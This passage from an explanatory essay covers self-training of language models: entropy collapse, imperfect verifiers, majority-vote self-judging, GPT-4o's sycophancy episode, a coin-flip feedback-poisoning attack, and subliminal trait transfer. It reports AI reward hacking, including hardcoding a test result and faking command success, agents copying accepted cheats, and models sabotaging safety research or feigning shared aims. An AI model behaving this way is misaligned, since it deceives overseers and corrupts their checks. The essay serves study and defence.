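A recent experiment suggests that some of the narrowing comes from avoidable choices in training. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, finetuned it on its own answers without checking them, and repeated this for five rounds. They tracked the model's entropy,

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$$

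which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two.

Average accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly moved, from 57.3 to 56.7 percent, but it did not reflect other changes in the model. The entropy of the model's answers fell by 60 percent over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117. Accuracy on the fifth of the test answers in which the model was most confident fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent.

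In theory, training a model on its own unselected answers doesn't push it in any direction on average, so none of this had to happen. Sumit and colleagues identified two ways their standard loop departed from this ideal. It trained on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that answer, and it used top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens.

| Training loop | Entropy kept per round | Left after four rounds |
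|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling | 79.5% | 40% |
| Two passes, full sampling | 85.6% | 54% |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% | 79% |
| One pass, full sampling | 100.3% | 101% |

The last row comes from a single run, but it agrees with the theory. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues trained for ten epochs per stage, and Shumailov and colleagues for five or ten, so repeated passes over the same data may account for part of the collapse in both experiments.

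Rescaling the model's probabilities after each round removed most of the overconfidence. Mixing in human reference answers made the model underconfident, clearly so when they made up half the data.

### What a verifier changes

The collapse results don't carry over directly to a loop with a verifier, because the verifier can add information from outside the model. But most verifiers make mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear model that trains on its own data after an imperfect verifier has removed the points that look implausible. The model's estimate would only drift without the verifier, but each round of filtering pulls it towards the verifier's own estimate. It converges there if the amount of accepted data keeps growing.

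Suppose the true value is 10, the model's initial estimate is 8, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round of training halves the gap between the two estimates. The model's next four estimates are 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81, approaching 11. Its error falls from 2 to 0.5 and then 0.25, before rising towards 1. A developer who saw only the first two rounds would have no warning of the decline. A verifier that rewards the wrong thing would move the model towards it just as steadily.

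Yi and colleagues saw the early gains in practice. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times, each time on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. Its final score on a measure of distance from real images was 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. The verifier had itself been trained on those 60,000 digits, so the retraining passed on what the verifier had learned from them. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed.

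They also finetuned a small language model for 15 rounds on its own news summaries, keeping the one-eighth that overlapped most with human summaries. The model's score rose and then leveled off. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting value, so the model neither improved nor collapsed.

A model trained on another model's outputs can outperform that model even when a mediocre verifier selects the data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained models on arithmetic problems that another model had solved. Without verification, training on 10 million samples, 50 times the size of the generator's own training set, still produced a model worse than the generator. The new model overtook the generator when verifier quality reached about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is a perfect verifier.

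That experiment covers a single round, and later rounds can undo the gain. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on the same amount of reward-filtered mathematics data each round first improved and then got worse. Models improved more steadily when the amount increased each round, although some still declined after very extensive finetuning.

Selecting answers by the model's own confidence doesn't bring in outside information. When Sumit and colleagues kept the more confident half of the answers, the model became overconfident faster than when they kept a random half, though they ran this only once. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) likewise warns that selecting data by quality scores, including confidence, often speeds up the loss of variance.

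### Fewer ways of being right

A good verifier protects accuracy but not variety. If it checks only final answers, it accepts correct geometry solutions equally whether they use algebra or a diagram, so the drift described in the bridge example can continue among the correct solutions.

Reinforcement learning also favors whichever method is already common. Suppose a toy model has one adjustable number, or logit, for each of three outcomes. It succeeds by algebra in 4 percent of attempts, succeeds with a diagram in 1 percent, and fails in 95 percent. A small step along the gradient of the expected reward $p$ changes the logit of method $i$ in proportion to $\pi_i(1-p)$, so algebra's logit rises four times as fast as the diagram's. By the time the success rate reaches 95 percent, algebra accounts for about 98 percent of the correct solutions, up from 80 percent. Perfect imitation of one filtered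 batch would have kept its share at 80 percent. The numbers will differ in real models, which share weights between methods. But *PEAR* (2025) cites a similar finding for language models, that reinforcing outputs that are probable and better than average systematically lowers entropy.

Entropy also falls when a model stops making mistakes, so falling entropy alone doesn't prove that anything valuable has been lost. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore measures variety only among valid correct solutions. It calculates an effective number of methods by raising $e$ to the power of the entropy of the methods those solutions use. In the toy model, this number falls from 1.65 to about 1.1. It would have stayed at 1.65 if training had only turned failures into successes and kept the same mix of methods.

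Most published measurements use the cruder total entropy. In a training log in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of a search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy falls during reinforcement learning with verifiers, and that models whose entropy falls further also have less reliable confidence. The fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues found is more informative, because it shows that the model no longer solves some problems even in 256 attempts.

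Developers have tried several remedies:

- They can add a bonus for entropy to the reward or the advantage. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) does the latter, after finding that entropy is high at words that steer the reasoning, such as "because" and "however". According to *STARE* (2026), such bonuses can make training oscillate, and penalties for low entropy depend heavily on their exact strength.
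- They can sample more randomly, but *STARE* reports that this only delays the fall.
- They can penalize distance from an earlier model. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that this also limits how far the reward can rise.
- They can wait for trouble and go back. *Long-MDR* (2026) watches for a sustained fall in entropy while the reward has stopped rising. It then returns to the last version before the fall and resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and smaller steps.

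*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* also lists clipping among the suspected causes. If clipping limits each update to a 20 percent relative increase, an output with a probability of 50 percent can rise to 60 percent, while one at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent. Good but rare solutions therefore need many more updates to become common.

Rolling back seems the most sensible of these remedies, because it doesn't interfere with useful falls in entropy. But developers can't tell from a plateau in the reward which methods have disappeared, so they would still need to measure variety among correct solutions.

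### The loop as developers run it

The conditions behind the worst collapse results rarely occur together. STaR and ReST-EM filtered their solutions and restarted from the original model in every round, and DeepSeek did the same once when building R1, so the weights had little chance to drift over successive rounds. The results on verifiers are more relevant to loops like these than the experiment in Nature. Those results predict early gains followed by a plateau, and ReST-EM's second round on programming made results worse.

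Continuous reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of degradation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through about 650 rounds of training on the same weights without any human text. Its answer keys and tests rewarded correct answers, so a collapse in accuracy was unlikely, but they did nothing to preserve different ways of reaching those answers. The likely result is a narrower range of solutions, which matters most for hard problems that only an unusual approach can solve.

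When a model judges its own answers, no outside information enters the loop, so this kind of self-training is the closest to refitting the bell curve. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found that the benefit runs out within a few rounds. Training separate copies of the model on a debate, however, kept the gains going for longer.

Much of the text in records of real use comes from users and environments, but the usual masking leaves that text out of the training targets. Hardt's result therefore doesn't apply to repeated training on these records unless developers also train on the environment's responses or mix in human text.

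## How errors and bad incentives enter the loop

A verifier can keep a repeatedly trained model from collapsing, but most verifiers sometimes pass a wrong answer. In the online shop, the agent might add a line that returns 12.5 for the exact cart used in `test_total`. The shop would still charge the wrong amount for other carts, but if no other test checks cart totals, the trajectory enters the training data with a reward of 1.

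The number of such errors depends on how often the model succeeds. If the verifier passes every right answer and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, and a share $p$ of the attempts are right, the share of wrong answers in the kept data is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}$$

For a verifier that passes 2 percent of wrong answers, this gives:

| Success rate | Wrong answers among the kept data |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
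| 1% | 66% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 0.5% |

The same verifier does little harm on problems of medium difficulty, but it is nearly useless on very hard ones, where developers most want new data. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 64 attempts produce on average 1.3 wrong solutions that pass the verifier and 0.06 correct ones.

Capping the number of solutions kept per problem raises the share of them that are wrong. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each of two problems, with a success rate of 80 percent on one and 5 percent on the other. A cap of 10 solutions per problem raises the share of kept solutions that are wrong from about 2.6 percent to about 9 percent.

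Some verifiers accept fewer than 2 percent of wrong answers. In an experiment in Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 code submissions that cheated on a test. If it missed other wrong answers at the same rate and only 5 percent of attempts were correct, about 10 percent of the kept data would still be wrong. Other verifiers do far worse. Most of the attempts that Kongsilp's customer-service judge accepted were failures.

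In reinforcement learning, the verifier's error rate changes as the model trains. Suppose that on a hard problem, the model produces a correct solution in 0.1 percent of its attempts and a wrong solution that the verifier accepts in 2 percent. Both earn the same reward. In a toy model with one logit per outcome, the wrong solution's logit rises 20 times as fast as the correct one's. A verifier that misses few wrong answers at the start can end up missing most of them, because the model has learned to write the kind that the verifier accepts.

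### When the model is its own judge

If a model judges its own answers, training also changes how it judges them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B much as TTRL does, using a majority vote among 32 answers. They used three sets of mathematics problems for training and tested it on separate competition problems.

At first this worked well. The model's peak score was about twice its original score on all three sets, and on two of them it matched the score of a model trained on the true answers. On the third, a difficult set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the score rose for 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving gradually. The score also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training continued for more than two passes.

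After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. All its attempts then agreed, so it earned close to the maximum reward. Giving the same answer every time is also easier to learn than difficult mathematics. Similarly, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

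TTRL reported no such collapse on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and Shafayat and colleagues found none when they trained on the same set. They suggest that with so few problems, the model soon settles on one answer to each, and training stops changing the weights. With a large set, training keeps reaching problems on which the model's attempts disagree, so the model can still earn more reward by learning a shortcut that works on every problem.

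*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that rewards for agreement or confidence failed under prolonged training in every model it tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for confidence. The damage can be narrow, though. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that collapsed under majority voting did about as well as before on other kinds of tasks, probably because they had learned to insert a wrong final answer while their reasoning stayed largely intact. As of October 2026, the conditions under which training without answer keys works were still unsettled, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

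Shafayat and colleagues prevented or delayed the collapse in two ways that need no answer key. The first was to use the original model's majority votes as the answers throughout training, which kept training stable with about the same performance. Because those answers stay fixed, the model can't get more reward by giving every problem the same answer. The second was to train only on the third of DAPO where the votes were most lopsided. These were mostly easier problems, on which the majority is more often right, and the model kept improving over three passes. This fits the arithmetic of imperfect verifiers, but it means giving up the harder problems.

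### Rewards for pleasing people

Users can supply a judgment from outside the model, but they may reward an answer because they like it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

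OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings.

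An extra reward can change which answer training favors if it has enough weight. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. The switch comes at about 29 percent.

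OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training now rewarded, so they were unlikely to reveal what was wrong with that reward. No test measured sycophancy, though some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the evaluations and A/B results, which it later called the wrong decision.

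### Poisoned feedback

The users who rated GPT-4o presumably meant no harm, but hostile users can also influence training through their feedback. *FDI* (2024) demonstrated attacks on code generators through user feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied what one hostile user could do with ordinary access, which lets them write prompts and rate answers but not write the answers. The attacker therefore asks the model to flip a coin, and to say that a "wag" is an African animal if it lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails. The attacker then approves the first answer and rejects the second. Because of the coin flip, the model gives the false answer often enough for the attacker to rate it, but not so often that training can't make it much more likely.

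Hillel and colleagues finetuned Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 came from the attack. The model then chose a false statement about the wag over a true one 65 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. For false financial news, adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false choices from 34 to 73 percent. Adding more ordinary ratings hardly helped. Hillel and colleagues suspect that this is because the poisoned ratings all push in one direction, while ordinary ratings concern other matters and don't cancel them.

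The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. False claims about the wag or the news appeared only when many ratings were poisoned, and even 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000 produced them in just 16 percent of answers. Code was a worrying exception, because with 200 poisoned ratings, 60 percent of the model's programs for certain web requests switched off a security check. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who ran only that test would not have noticed the attack.

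These were small models trained on unfiltered feedback, and 10,000 ratings is very few compared with what a large company collects. A hundred ratings might have no effect among 40 million. But if the effect depends on the number of such ratings rather than their share of the total, collecting more feedback won't protect a company.

### From cheating to wider misconduct

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that a faulty reward can cause damage beyond the behavior it encourages. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Anthropic's researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or in extra training documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where these tricks worked. The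 model learned to cheat, and in unrelated tests it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people, and pretended to share its developers' aims.

Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat but does not become broadly misaligned. A likely explanation is that human text links cheating with bad character, so a model that cheats against its instructions learns to act like a bad character in general, whereas a model that cheats with permission is only following instructions.

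Models also learned to cheat readily in later experiments, but the results differ on how this affects their other behavior. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the study with models whose weights are public. In one test, an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. Four Olmo models that had learned from documents how to cheat, each in a separate training run, framed the colleague in 15, 25, 39 and 65 percent of trials. Most other tests showed little misconduct, and Golechha and colleagues agree that their results on inoculation prompting are too noisy to conclude much from.

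Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of coding tasks without telling them about any tricks for cheating. The models found many on their own, such as replacing the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. They showed almost no wider misconduct, even when the prompt called cheating profoundly unsafe and training rewarded it anyway. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a disposition. The same two models did become broadly misaligned after supervised finetuning on bad examples.

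In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a result closer to Anthropic's when they trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Misconduct rose as the model began to cheat, but inoculation prompting kept it about as low as in models that never cheated. Cheating on tests can therefore lead to wider misconduct but often doesn't, and nobody can yet reliably predict which models it will affect.

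Agents can also pick up cheating without any training. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and told them not to cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated if they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent if they saw only honest work. Some models resisted, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

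The weights never changed in Vaid's experiments, so the habit was in the context and mostly disappeared when the context was removed. But many developers now collect trajectories from agents that work together. If a faulty test accepts one cheat, the agents could fill a batch with imitations that the test also accepts, and finetuning on them would make the habit permanent. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in a training set do lasting harm.

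### Traits that pass through filtered data

A model can pass a bad habit to its next version even if every example that displays the habit is removed from the training data, according to a line of research that began in 2025. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred a particular animal write sequences of numbers, and they filtered out any other text. A student model trained on the numbers came to prefer the same animal. They called this subliminal learning and found it mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

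A simplified calculation suggests why a shared base helps. Let the base have weights $\Theta$ and the teacher $\Theta + \varepsilon v$, where $v$ is the direction in which acquiring the trait moved the weights and $\varepsilon$ is small. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the base's by about $\varepsilon Jv$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student starts at $\Theta$ and takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by $\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}Jv$. The part of this change along $v$ is proportional to

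$$v^{\top}J^{\top}Jv = \lVert Jv\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Imitating the teacher on any text, even lists of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher's trait or leaves it where it was. The argument depends on both models having the same $J$, which unrelated models don't.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models to test how much a shared base matters. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of the students developed the teacher's preference more strongly than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19 percent did, typically by less than one percentage point. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base, but it is far stronger with one, and the models in the loop always share one.

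Part of the signal is how often the teacher begins a sequence with each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at those frequencies, and these still transferred 40 to 92 percent of the preference in Pythia models. The preference also transferred when the student wrote the text and the teacher only supplied probabilities, as in self-distillation.

Filtering out one such pattern may not be enough. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) made the numbers from two teachers identical, so the answers differed only in how many numbers they contained and how the teachers split them up. The students' preferences still depended on which teacher they had learned from, but now shifted in the opposite direction.

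Restarting from the base model in every round, as STaR and ReST-EM do, doesn't reliably remove a trait either. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for owls and had it write numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, had that copy write more numbers, and continued for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the next in 56 percent, and the tenth in 21 percent. The original model never mentioned them. Two of the three starting models were chosen because more of their output survived the filter, so the rate of decay may not be typical.

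A fondness for owls is harmless, and most of these experiments used small models and adapters. Researchers dispute whether the effect survives when training changes all the weights, though Tang and colleagues observed it in a 160-million-parameter model. The trait also faded from one generation to the next, so the evidence suggests that it can persist, but not that it grows. The effect would matter most if a developer found that a model had learned to deceive and tried to make its data usable by deleting the deceptive examples.

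### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers have mostly run safety tests on a finished model before releasing it. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 300 independent trials, its true rate of dangerous answers to that kind of prompt is probably below 1 percent. After the next update, that estimate applies only to the old version, which is no longer in use.

Frequent updates also give rare mistakes many chances to occur. Suppose each new version has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious flaw. A company that releases a version every five hours has a 29 percent chance of introducing at least one flaw in a week. If it tests every version and catches nine flaws out of ten, the chance that at least one gets through falls to 3 percent in a week, but over a year it is still 83 percent.

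A second difficulty is that a model's present behavior may be a poor guide to how later training will change it. Jose and Stastny finetuned Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as compatible with good behavior, hoping to protect it in advance as inoculation prompting does. The model seemed to absorb the message. It defended the idea when challenged and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. But after reinforcement learning had taught both models to cheat, the one trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other, which was the opposite of what the tests of its beliefs had suggested.

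Results can also depend on the setting of the test. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions that precede every conversation, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still detected the trait. Vaid's agents would have looked fairly honest in tests of each agent alone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies for misconduct can also hide it, so that it appears only in response to particular triggers. Tests have to cover the situations in which people will use the model, and when a model learns from use, both the model and those situations keep changing.

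### Catching and undoing mistakes

The most obvious safeguard is to retest every update, as both Cursor and OpenAI do. The GPT-4o update is the best evidence that this isn't enough, because it passed OpenAI's tests. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy, which should catch the same mistake next time. It also promised to let behavioral problems block a release even when the measurements look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. The testers' unease about GPT-4o supports giving hands-on testing more weight, but such testing takes longer than a five-hour cycle allows.

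Held-out checks have better experimental support. These tests never contribute to the reward, so the model gains nothing by exploiting them. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped training when the model's score on them peaked. Its scores on the other test sets were also close to their best at that point. A small amount of reliable data can therefore guard a much larger run against collapse, at least if the failure is as large as this one, but a rare flaw wouldn't show up in 174 problems.

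Vaid recommends a similar check before a system accepts any work, using tests that the agents can't see. The experiments didn't try this, but they suggest that early checks matter, since a note saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance lowered copying only from 96 to 68 percent. In data selection, a second verifier could remove most of the wrong answers that the first one passes. If it also passes 2 percent of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the share of wrong data at a 5 percent success rate falls from 28 percent to 0.8 percent. A second verifier wouldn't help if it relied on the same faulty test as the first.

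A developer can also record where each training example came from, including the model version that wrote it, the account that rated it and the verifier it passed. If a verifier turns out to be faulty, the developer can find every trajectory that passed it. A hundred ratings of coin-flip prompts from one account would stand out, although an attacker could spread them over many accounts. Subliminal learning is another reason to keep these records, because an example's text may not reveal that a flawed model wrote it. So far, the case for record-keeping is inferred from the attacks and failures, not from trials of the practice.

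When a flaw gets through, the fastest remedy is to restore an earlier version. OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, and was possible because OpenAI had kept a version it trusted and the problem had become obvious within days. With a new version every five hours, two days would have produced about ten more, each trained on users' reactions to the one before. Restoring the old weights would leave those reactions and the flawed models' outputs in the training pool, so the developer would also have to remove them before resuming training.
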